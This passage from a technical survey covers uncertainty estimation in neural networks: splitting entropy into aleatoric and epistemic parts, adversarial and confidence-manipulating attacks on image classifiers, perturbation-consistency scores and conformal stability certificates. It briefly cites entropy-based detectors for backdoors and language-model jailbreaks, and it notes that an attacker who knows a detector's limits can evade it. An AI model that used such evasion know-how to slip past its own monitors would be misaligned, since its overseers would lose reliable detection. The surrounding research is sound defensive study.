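Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. The proof uses two types of input. Type 0 inputs have coin flips as labels, while type 1 inputs all have the same label, a single hidden bit. Training data of type 0 alone never reveal the bit, so the mutual information for a type 1 input stays at 1 bit however much of this data one collects. A single type 1 example would reduce it to zero.

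Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The third kind matters most for a model facing unfamiliar inputs. It also doesn't shrink as familiar data accumulate, so the objection that epistemic uncertainty shrinks this way applies only to the second kind.

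An ensemble can still miss epistemic uncertainty. Young trained eight small networks across many versions of this problem. Each version had its own hidden bit, which type 1 labels now matched only 90% of the time. The true mutual information was 0.53 bits, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Because the networks had no way to determine the bit, training on log loss pushed them all toward answering (0.5, 0.5), and they came to agree. Their agreement on (0.5, 0.5) is the first row of the table above, which the split labels purely aleatoric, although most of the uncertainty here is epistemic.

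Most ensembles are trained on one dataset rather than on many versions of a problem. Young analyzes this case for linear models with more weights than training examples. The models' disagreement, measured as a variance, is proportional to the square of the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling that scale therefore quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty without changing what the models have learned.

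### Replies and alternatives

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply to Wimmer and colleagues that their requirements are really choices about the loss function. The entropy split follows from the log loss. Squared error gives a different split, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies to each label separately. If p is a member's probability for the label and p̄ the average over members, then

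p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The total is 0.25 in both of the first two rows of the table, but the variance is 0 in the first and 0.24 in the second, so this split separates the two cases just as well. Shifting all the probabilities by the same amount doesn't change the variance, which answers the objection about shifts.

With the log loss, by contrast, differences between members count for more when a probability is close to 0. This can help when a rare label matters, such as a dangerous disease. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides mutual information into approximate contributions from each class. A given variance counts fifty times as much when the average probability is 0.01 as when it is 0.5. A system can then refer a case to a person because of doubt about one critical class. *probly* (2026) lists further alternatives, including measures based on distances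 between distributions and on credal sets (unweighted sets of plausible distributions).

Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the two-way split and ask how much a given kind of new data, used with a given training method, would reduce the uncertainty that matters for a given decision. This question takes account of where the data come from, as Young's example requires. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) likewise recommends thinking in terms of tasks and sources of uncertainty. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the dichotomy by arguing that what counts as reducible always depends on the set-up, and that critics have found flaws only in particular formulas.

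A simulation by Alamri and colleagues illustrates this dependence. Networks that were too small for the task were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. This excess would normally be classed as aleatoric because more data didn't remove it, but a wider network did. In another run, a network trained on few examples was over-confident, and more data raised its entropy while making its probabilities more accurate.

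Researchers still use the original split despite the criticism. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as standard for choosing training examples, declining to answer and detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but uses it because it is widespread and has worked in practice. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead adopts the variance split, and cites a 2025 finding that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty do little better than chance when the data are ambiguous.

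Better formulas probably won't solve the practical problem. Mucsányi and colleagues also tested a second decomposition from a family that includes splits based on other losses, and its two parts were highly correlated as well. If all members of an ensemble give the same output, any measure of their disagreement is zero. Alamri and colleagues add a third term they call grounding, which is the divergence between the average prediction and the true label probabilities. It is large when an ensemble is unanimous, confident and wrong, but calculating it requires the true probabilities, which a deployed system doesn't have.

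## Do adversarial inputs raise a model's entropy?

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph of a cat, that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. People usually can't see the alteration, so the correct label stays the same and an error is a clear sign of brittleness. The model's entropy when it makes such an error can be high or low, depending mainly on how far the attack moves the input past the decision boundary.

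Take a classifier with two labels, whose logit is the log-odds of the correct one. An attack moves it from +3 to a negative value:

| Logit | Probability of the correct label | Answer | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (original) | 95.3% | right | 0.28 bits | 0.07 bits |
| −0.2 (just past the boundary) | 45.0% | wrong | 0.99 bits | 1.15 bits |
| −6 (far past it) | 0.25% | wrong | 0.025 bits | 8.66 bits |

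An attack that stops as soon as the answer is wrong ends near −0.2, where entropy is more than three times its original level. An attack that keeps raising the loss continues to −6, where entropy is less than a tenth of the original. On the way it passes −3, where entropy is back to its original 0.28 bits, so an engineer monitoring only entropy couldn't distinguish that wrong answer from the original right one.

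### Weak and strong attacks

In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that attacks could produce either low or high entropy in classifiers that label images as real or AI-generated. Successful white-box attacks, which use the network's weights to work out which changes raise the loss, tended to produce low entropy. Successful black-box attacks, which rely only on the network's outputs, often produced high entropy. The researchers attribute this to black-box attacks lacking the information to move an image much beyond the decision boundary. The stopping rule probably matters too, since Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, describe Square, one of the black-box attacks, as changing an image at random until the label flips.

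In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On unaltered images, the error rate rose with entropy, as expected. Under PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard white-box attack that raises the loss in repeated steps, the error rate was high even among images with very low entropy. Across the attacks, higher loss went with lower entropy. DeepFool, a weaker attack that ends close to the decision boundary, left entropy higher.

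This correlation is unavoidable with two labels, because when the model is wrong, its entropy can only fall as its loss rises. With ten labels, an attack could in principle reduce the correct label's probability to zero and leave the other nine equally likely, which would give an entropy of 3.17 bits. Entropy still fell, which suggests that strong attacks usually raise the probability of one particular wrong label.

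Methods such as Tent, which adapt a network by lowering its entropy, would therefore reinforce these errors. Ma and colleagues instead propose adjusting the input, first to raise the network's entropy and then to lower it. Adding this step to an existing defence for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under the most damaging attack from 51% to 58%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84% to 79%.

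Zhang and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on entropy. If an image's entropy falls outside these limits, they treat the image as attacked and reverse its label, which is possible because there are only two labels. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the limits can keep entropy in the normal range, so they add a second check that doesn't rely on the entropy of a single output.

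### Attacked cats and dogs

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, tested whether uncertainty could identify attacked photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, retrained its last layers with dropout, and compared three scores: the entropy of a single pass, the entropy of the average over 20 passes with dropout switched on, and the mutual information across those passes. The images to tell apart from the attacked ones were ordinary test photographs and copies with random noise. The table shows the AUROCs, with a range where the results differed between the two attack strengths:

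| Attack | Entropy, single pass | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Repeated steps | 0.30–0.32 | 0.07 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUROC of 0.05 means that the attacked image had the *lower* entropy in 95% of pairs. Smith and Gal explain that an attack reduces entropy as a side effect of lowering the probability of the correct class or raising that of a wrong one. They also suspect that the dataset contains many ambiguous photographs, whose high entropy causes false alarms.

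Reversing the rule to flag low entropy would give an AUROC of 0.95 on the same images. But it would also flag the clearest ordinary photographs and miss attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

The one-step attack changed the label only about half the time, compared with 74% to 92% for the other attacks. No score detected it reliably, and when Smith and Gal excluded the failed attempts, even mutual information fell to 0.49–0.50.

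They also showed why mutual information might do better than entropy by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Fading one digit into another pixel by pixel gives a double exposure unlike anything in the training set, while morphing them with a second network gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy rose for both kinds of blend, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the double exposures.

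However, mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, so an attack that makes the average prediction confident enough will also suppress mutual information. Smith and Gal also found "holes" in the dropout network's uncertainty, where the network was confident about images that didn't look like any digit. Combining several dropout networks removed some of these holes.

More elaborate models have similar problems. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, studied Gaussian process classifiers, a smoother stand-in for Bayesian networks, and found that both confidence and uncertainty can look normal when the output is wrong. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested networks that output a distribution over label probabilities. Under attacks meant only to change the label, the networks' uncertainty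 no longer reliably indicated which answers were correct.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the most common defence. During training, a program attacks the network's inputs and the network learns to give the correct labels anyway. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, prove for two classes that this raises entropy. Suppose label A is correct with probability z for some input, the model gives it probability α, and an attacker can shift the model's output by β away from whichever label is correct. The expected loss is

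−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best output:

α = z − β(2z − 1)

Without an attacker, β is 0 and the best output is the true probability z. With an attacker, the best output is closer to 0.5. For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, it is 0.74, which raises entropy from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. Lower confidence is better here because at an output of 0.9 the attacker could reduce label B's probability to zero, making the loss infinite in the 10% of cases where B is correct. The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between model and attacker, which may not happen in practice.

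The extra entropy therefore helps protect the model against attack, but it also makes the model under-confident on unaltered inputs. Ledda and colleagues checked this on 23 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant networks. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 14 of 15 networks were under-confident, and confidence averaged 19 percentage points below accuracy. On ImageNet, 7 of 8 were under-confident, with an average gap of 11.5 points. In an extreme case, a ResNet-18 with 86% accuracy had a mean confidence of about 47%.

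Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust networks with normally trained versions of the same architectures. The robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, which the paper calls being less over-confident. The paper also reports mean calibration errors of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the normal ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The first figure agrees with Ledda and colleagues' results, but the second can't be an ordinary expected calibration error, because most of the normal networks were about 95% accurate and very confident, which limits that error to roughly 0.1. The robust networks' lower confidence on unaltered images therefore doesn't reflect better calibration, and their calibration is probably worse.

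The picture is different under attack. This table shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10, for two ordinary networks and two robust ones with the same architectures (figures are AUROCs):

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD (white-box) | Square (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
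| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The ordinary networks' confidence was still useful under Square, but it was much worse than guessing under PGD. A 2026 test also produced a ranking below chance on attacked inputs. The robust networks did well under both attacks and slightly worse on unaltered images. Grabinski and colleagues saw little difference between the two groups under Square when they averaged over all the networks, and they suspect that robust networks have mainly learned to handle the kind of attack used in training.

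Robustness and calibration seem to be related for individual inputs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that predictions are more likely to be badly calibrated for inputs that are easy to attack. They improved calibration, including on shifted data, by training the network toward softer labels for those inputs. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) reports that networks grew over-confident late in adversarial training, when their resistance to new attacks was also getting worse, and proposes that the over-confidence contributes to the decline.

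High entropy under attack can also give a false impression of robustness. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising the usual loss. Under PGD, these networks had higher entropy than both ordinary and adversarially trained ones, and the accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to 56%. But images altered to fool an ordinary network still fooled the new ones, so the weak points remained and PGD had only become worse at finding them. Combining the new training with adversarial training gave better protection against both kinds of attack.

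*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that extremely high or low confidence makes a model look harder to attack than it is. Adjusting the over-confident models' temperature before testing removed much of their apparent robustness. Evaluators should therefore recalibrate models before comparing their resistance to attack.

### When confidence is the target

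In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed that small changes to a network's inputs can make it less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones, without changing any of the answers. In their example, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a tank, but also labelled a picture of binoculars "tank", with low confidence. After the attack, it was more confident about the binoculars.

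This attack needs smaller alterations than an ordinary one because no input has to cross a decision boundary, and someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice it. It affected ImageNet classifiers whether the uncertainty was estimated from softmax confidence, dropout or an ensemble. Under the strongest version, about a fifth of one network's most confident predictions were wrong. The attack is harder to carry out in practice because the attacker has to know which answers are correct.

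Cruder attacks don't require this knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes between attacks that lower uncertainty everywhere, so that a system accepts cases it should have referred to a person, and attacks that raise it everywhere, so that people start to ignore the system's outputs or have too many cases to review. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) also covers attacks that change a classifier's confidence without changing its labels.

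Bayesian averaging doesn't prevent attacks from manipulating a model's entropy. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on a network trained on MNIST digits, with images of letters as the unfamiliar inputs. The attacks raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters until the difference had almost disappeared. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it.

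Adversarial training helps somewhat, although it is meant to protect labels. Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker could move each image's entropy between its lowest and highest reachable values. Each CIFAR-10 network's average range was between 0.34 and 0.92, excluding one network whose result they consider unreliable (the units are presumably nats, so the maximum for ten labels is 2.30). They also lowered the entropy of images from unfamiliar classes to disguise them. For five of six robust networks, the AUROC for detecting these images fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The sixth, which had been the best detector before the attack, fell from 0.840 to 0.348.

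### Entropy inside the network

Some recent work measures entropy in a network's hidden layers, where an attack may be detectable before it affects the output. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to many different images. They applied softmax to the activations of each layer, as if the neurons were labels, and calculated the entropy of the result. In the early layers, attacked and unaltered images had similar entropy. In the middle layers, some attacked images had lower entropy, and in the deepest layers the entropies of the two groups were clearly separate.

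The attacked images' entropy was also close to that of the pattern alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that a few strong features from the pattern dominate the network's response, and the original photograph becomes like background noise. This result suggests where the network's confidence comes from, while output entropy can show only that the network is confident. But low entropy in a hidden layer isn't the same as certainty about a label. As with logits, the entropy can also fall because all the activations have grown.

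Sun and colleagues used the finding to repair networks. They altered a small set of clean images to lower the entropy of a hidden layer and trained the network to label these images correctly. Across seven networks, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 2 points.

The most useful layer depends on the threat. *EntropyScan* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training, in models that process images and text. It uses the entropy of the model's attention, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over parts of the image. The first layer gave the best signal in 80 of 96 tests, and the signal faded with depth, the reverse of the pattern for universal perturbations. The two results don't conflict, because a backdoor is a property of the model rather than of one input.

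*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses eight evenly spaced layers, rather than one, to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. At each token (a word or part of a word), the method uses the model's own output weights to convert each layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, then calculates the entropy of those probabilities. The detector uses both the level of each layer's entropy and how it changes from token to token. Unlike the entropy of raw activations, these values measure uncertainty about an output, namely the one the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

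## Does perturbing an input reveal brittleness that its entropy misses?

Entropy describes a model's output for one input, while brittleness concerns how that output changes when the input does. An engineer can test for brittleness directly by making small changes that shouldn't affect the label, such as a slight rotation or blur, and comparing the outputs. Each altered copy requires another pass through the model, so the test is worthwhile only if the copies provide information that the original output doesn't.

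### Splitting entropy over altered copies

Suppose an engineer alters an input in K ways and the model gives the outputs q₁, …, q_K, with average q̄. The algebra that splits an ensemble's entropy also works here, with alterations in place of models:

H(q̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(qₖ) + I(Y; T)

The average entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each copy. The last term is the mutual information between the label Y and the choice of alteration T, and it measures how much the output depends on the alteration. Here are three cases with six copies and two labels (in bits, rounded):

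| Outputs for the six copies | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four give (0.95, 0.05), two give (0.05, 0.95) | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| All give (0.65, 0.35) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| All give (0.95, 0.05) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the top row, a third of the copies get a different label, but the model's confidence on each copy is the same as in the bottom row. The obvious way to apply the OECD catalogue's metric is to perturb the inputs and average the entropies of the outputs. That average is 0.29 bits in both rows, so it doesn't detect the brittleness, even though the changed labels are visible in the same six outputs. Total entropy does rise in the top row, but it can't be used to tell that unstable prediction from the stable, ambiguous one in the middle row.

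Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, use this split for image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They note that two widely cited papers attributed the variation between altered copies to aleatoric uncertainty and a third attributed it to epistemic uncertainty, all without quantitative evidence. They favour the epistemic reading, arguing that if a network has learned perfectly from altered copies of its training images, its output for those images no longer depends on the alteration, so the mutual information is zero. A positive value for a new image therefore suggests that the image differs from the training data, and training on it would remove the dependence.

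Researchers tested this with a network trained on street scenes from a video game, then showed it photographs of real streets. They used four versions of each image: the original, a horizontally flipped copy, a copy with added noise, and a copy with both changes. Mutual information separated real from game scenes with an AUROC of 0.93 or 0.94, depending on how they combined the scores of individual pixels. Total entropy scored 0.32 or 0.70.

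The test's design probably explains part of this large gap. The researchers had randomly swapped some labels in the game scenes, which gave the network a lot of aleatoric uncertainty about familiar images. In a simpler test with artificial shapes and no ambiguity, total entropy and mutual information both scored 0.95. When the familiar shapes had blurred edges and the unfamiliar ones didn't, total entropy fell to 0.48, while mutual information fell only to 0.92. On lung scans, mutual information had a modest advantage for one kind of shift and none or almost none for another. The split therefore seems most useful when familiar inputs are ambiguous.

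The perturbations must also leave the correct answer unchanged. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses flips and 90-degree rotations for vessel segmentation because they don't change what counts as a vessel, and they move pixels without blending them. The paper contrasts this with Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps the image fixed and varies the network.

### When the network has never seen such copies

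*Test-time augmentation* (TTA) averages a model's predictions over altered copies of an input, and engineers often use it to improve accuracy. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) tested it on models that classified 28 × 28 pixel medical images and were trained only on unaltered images. The alterations included flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur and changes in brightness and contrast.

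Averaging over 50 altered copies of each image reduced accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 that classified bowel tissue fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. With a single altered copy, this network's accuracy fell even further, by up to 43 points. Averaging more copies recovered only part of that loss, so the errors were mostly systematic. Medeiros attributes them partly to batch normalization, which used fixed scales from unaltered images, and partly to the images' low resolution, at which even a small rotation changes many pixels.

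Kahl and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to such a network, because it never learned to ignore the alterations. Its mutual information could be high only because rotated images are new to it, even if the original image was familiar. The loss of accuracy is still direct evidence of brittleness. Calibration error rose from 0.011 to 0.136 in one network but fell from 0.196 to 0.039 in the only network whose accuracy improved.

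### What a changed label implies about the margin

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared the two approaches directly. They altered each image with six mild operators:

- rotation by 2 degrees
- 10% more brightness
- 10% more contrast
- faint Gaussian noise
- slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75.

A vision-language model assigned the original class to all 360 altered images in a sample, although no people checked them.

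*Label stability* is the share of operators that leave the network's label unchanged. *Confidence deviation* is the average change in the network's top probability, whichever label that probability belongs to. The *consistency score* is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation. If the original output in the top row of the table above was (0.95, 0.05), label stability is 0.67. The confidence deviation is zero because the network is 95% confident in every copy, including those it labels differently. The consistency score is 0.83. Kalita and Singh also tried definitions that respond to a change of label, but these made little difference to the results.

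They then proved a simple bound on when a label can change. Let γ be the logit margin of the original image, and Δ the list of changes that an operator causes in the logits. If the label changes, a rival has caught up with the leading label, so the fall in the leader's logit and the rise in the rival's must together be at least γ. For a given size of Δ, the two logits close the gap fastest if the leader falls and the rival rises by the same amount. This gives

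γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a margin of 3, for example, no label can change unless ‖Δ‖ is at least 2.12, which corresponds to the leader falling by 1.5 and the rival rising by 1.5. The bound holds for any classifier that picks the label with the highest logit.

Whether a label changes therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the logits move. The altered copies can improve error detection only if, among images with the same original logits, the logits of misclassified images tend to move differently from those of correctly classified ones. Kalita and Singh prove that otherwise no score combining the logits with consistency can have a higher AUROC than the best score from the logits alone.

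### On clean images, consistency adds almost nothing

The experiments consisted of 201 evaluations on photographs, scenes and retinal scans. The table shows how well three scores separated right from wrong answers on unaltered images, measured by AUROC. The frozen networks kept their ImageNet weights, with only a new last layer trained for each task.

| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
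|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Entropy also beat consistency, scoring 0.870 on the frozen convolutional networks. Consistency needed seven passes for each image and in practice took 8 to 15 times as long. Label stability was especially weak among predictions with at least 90% confidence, where its AUROC was 0.508. A second check would be most valuable for these predictions, since a system would normally accept them.

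To find out why, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by margin and checked whether movement under perturbation predicted errors within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, not significantly different from guessing. Among images with similar margins, the operators moved misclassified images about as much as correctly classified ones, so the condition for redundancy seems to hold at least approximately.

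Altered copies did help when the researchers averaged the predictions instead of measuring how much they disagreed. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original image alone. This gain is consistent with the theorem, because confidence isn't necessarily the best score the logits allow. But it contrasts with Medeiros's results, probably because training on CIFAR-10 usually includes flips and small shifts.

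### Detecting errors is a different task from measuring brittleness

All these AUROCs measure how well a score detects errors on unaltered images. But a label that changes under slight blur shows brittleness whether or not the original label was correct, and the original output only partly predicts such changes. Across the frozen networks, the rank correlation between margin and label stability averaged 0.55, although a very high correlation was unlikely because so many images keep their label under every operator.

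Perturbing the input also shows which changes a model is sensitive to. JPEG compression changed the frozen convolutional networks' predicted labels for 21.7% of the CIFAR-10 images. The increase in brightness changed only 2.8%, although it altered the pixel values about twice as much. An engineer could not have predicted from the entropy of the original outputs that compression would change more labels.

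A model can also have high entropy without being brittle. Kalita and Singh trained one network's last layer for only 50 steps. The network was right 79% of the time, but its mean confidence was 25.5%, so its entropy must have been very high. Yet its predicted label stayed the same under 91% of the alterations, compared with 94% when the last layer was fully trained.

It is less clear how far such results extend to other changes. Across the thirteen architectures, the ranking by accuracy on clean images almost perfectly predicted the ranking on corrupted images, and the consistency score added nothing to that prediction. The score also detected shifts less well than confidence did. When thresholds were chosen on some corruptions and tested on others, its balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for shifted and unshifted data) was 0.72, compared with 0.94 for confidence. Stronger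 alterations didn't help either. The score's AUROC for errors on clean images fell from 0.903 at the original, mildest setting to 0.755 at the highest of five settings.

### Noise and attacks

The altered copies should add information when something has corrupted the original logits. Kalita and Singh tested this with 19 kinds of corruption on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Over all 19 together, the consistency score detected errors slightly less well than entropy (0.828 against 0.837), but on the four kinds of noise it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

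The networks were also most over-confident under noise, with mean confidence 38 points above accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, adding consistency to confidence tended to help more when the networks were more over-confident (a rank correlation of 0.88). Blur was the most useful operator under noise, scoring 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label then changes, the noise probably produced the original answer.

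These gains didn't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of shift. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to combine confidence and consistency into one score. Consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.002 when the data covered every family of corruption except noise. When blur was left out instead, consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046. They conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. That may be slightly too pessimistic for noise, since testing consistency by blurring the input needs no labels and an engineer can often recognise noise from the pixels alone. The engineer would still have to know in advance that blurring is the right test for noise.

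Adversarial inputs are the other exception. Strong attacks make a network very certain of a wrong label, so confidence points the wrong way. The table shows how well several scores separated attacked images from clean ones under PGD, for three limits on how much the attack could change each pixel (figures are AUROCs, and pixel values run from 0 to 255):

| Score | Limit of 2 | Limit of 4 | Limit of 8 |
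|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency score | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Movement of last-layer features | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would beat confidence here, and it did in all 42 runs at every limit. Movement in the network's internal features under the same six operators was an even better signal, perhaps because features can move a long way before the label changes.

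This attack was designed without regard to the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it, but most of the resulting attacks no longer changed the network's label. Kalita and Singh tested only one attack designed with knowledge of the detector, and they don't claim that the detector makes a network secure.

### Stable and wrong

A stable answer can still be wrong. On retinal scans, the frozen convolutional networks were right only 62% to 65% of the time, but their average consistency scores were between 0.93 and 0.95. Full retraining on the scans narrowed the gap between consistency and accuracy but did not close it.

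Part of the gap between consistency and accuracy arose because some diagnoses were more common in the test scans than in the training scans. Drusen, which are deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. One frozen network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers. Kalita and Singh corrected for the difference in frequency by adding to each label's logit the logarithm of the ratio of its test frequency to its training frequency. Averaged over all the networks they tested on these scans, this raised the share of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53% and removed about 40% of the gap.

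They also produced the problem deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training data. A network trained on the remaining data recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but its answers for them stayed the same under 82% of the alterations.

Mild perturbations would probably also miss errors caused by a misleading feature, such as the background in the Waterbirds photographs, because a slight rotation leaves the background in place. The patch-shuffling score of Lee and colleagues deliberately destroys the bird's shape, so an *unchanged* answer is the warning sign. How to interpret a stable answer therefore depends on whether the perturbation preserves or removes the evidence the model should use.

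### A certificate that the label won't change

The bound on the margin has a practical use that needs no altered copies of new images. An engineer first applies the six operators to a set of unlabelled calibration images and calculates for each one

R = √2 × (largest ‖Δ‖ over the six operators)

If an image's margin exceeds its R, no operator can change its label. R is unknown for a new image, so the engineer sets a threshold from the calibration images. With 1,000 calibration images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest R. The system certifies a new image if its margin is above this threshold, and this check takes a single pass.

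A certified image can change label only if its R is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the threshold. When new images come from the same source as the calibration images, a new image's R is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 1,001 values, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. Setting thresholds by rank in this way is called *conformal prediction*.

The guarantee held in all 84 runs. At the 5% level, the certificate covered 23.2% of images on average, and about 0.02% of all images were certified and then changed label. Certified answers were also correct more often (98.9%, compared with 82.6% for the rest), although the certificate guarantees only stability.

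The guarantee limits the share of *all* images that are both certified and unstable, which makes it weak when few images are certified. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the system certified only 1.2% of images, so the 5% limit would have held even if every one of them had changed label. The measured results are much better than the guarantee requires, but they cover only these six operators. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to corrupted images, because they no longer come from the same source as the calibration set. The system certified less than 1% of corrupted images, and none of those changed label.

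### Changing the model instead of the input

In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) propose measuring how far the distribution that a classifier has learned could change before its prediction does, as an alternative to estimating uncertainty. Nobody can tell from the training data how much future data will differ from them, but one can calculate how large a difference would change a given prediction.

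The method applies to classifiers that learn a joint distribution p(c, f) over classes c and features f. Imagine replacing a share ε of this distribution with any other distribution. The most damaging replacement puts all its probability on the second most likely class together with the observed features. If d is the difference between the joint probabilities of the top two classes, this replacement makes the classes tie when ε/(1 − ε) = d, so the prediction's *global robustness* is

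ε = d / (1 + d)

*Local robustness* instead involves contaminating each component of the model separately. A naive Bayes classifier treats features as independent once the class is known, so its components are the class frequencies and the distribution of each feature within each class.

Take two equally common diagnoses, A and B, and a model that sees one symptom:

| Symptom | Frequency in A | Frequency in B | Output | Entropy | Global robustness | Local robustness |
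|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 10% | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 bits | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Rare | 9% | 1% | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 bits | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The outputs and their entropies are identical, but a much smaller error in the learned distribution could overturn the diagnosis based on the rare symptom. This makes sense, since the model has seen fewer patients with that symptom. Entropy doesn't reflect the difference because it depends only on the class probabilities given the symptom, not on how common the symptom is.

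Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared eight measures on 14 datasets, including medical, credit and student records. They rejected the least reliable predictions one by one and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. Besides naive Bayes, they used generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one joint distribution. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets:

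| Setting | Entropy | Local robustness | Datasets on which local robustness was the best measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.893 | 0.887 | 6 |
| Generative forests | 0.847 | 0.896 | 7 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 training examples, 20% of their feature values corrupted | 0.830 | 0.842 | 9 |

With naive Bayes and ordinary training data, local robustness performed best on more datasets than any other measure, but entropy was slightly better on average because it was ahead by a large margin on some datasets. Local robustness did better when training data were scarce and corrupted, as expected from the argument for the method. Global robustness did much worse than entropy on several datasets, perhaps because it gives low scores to any unusual combination of features, including combinations the model classifies correctly.

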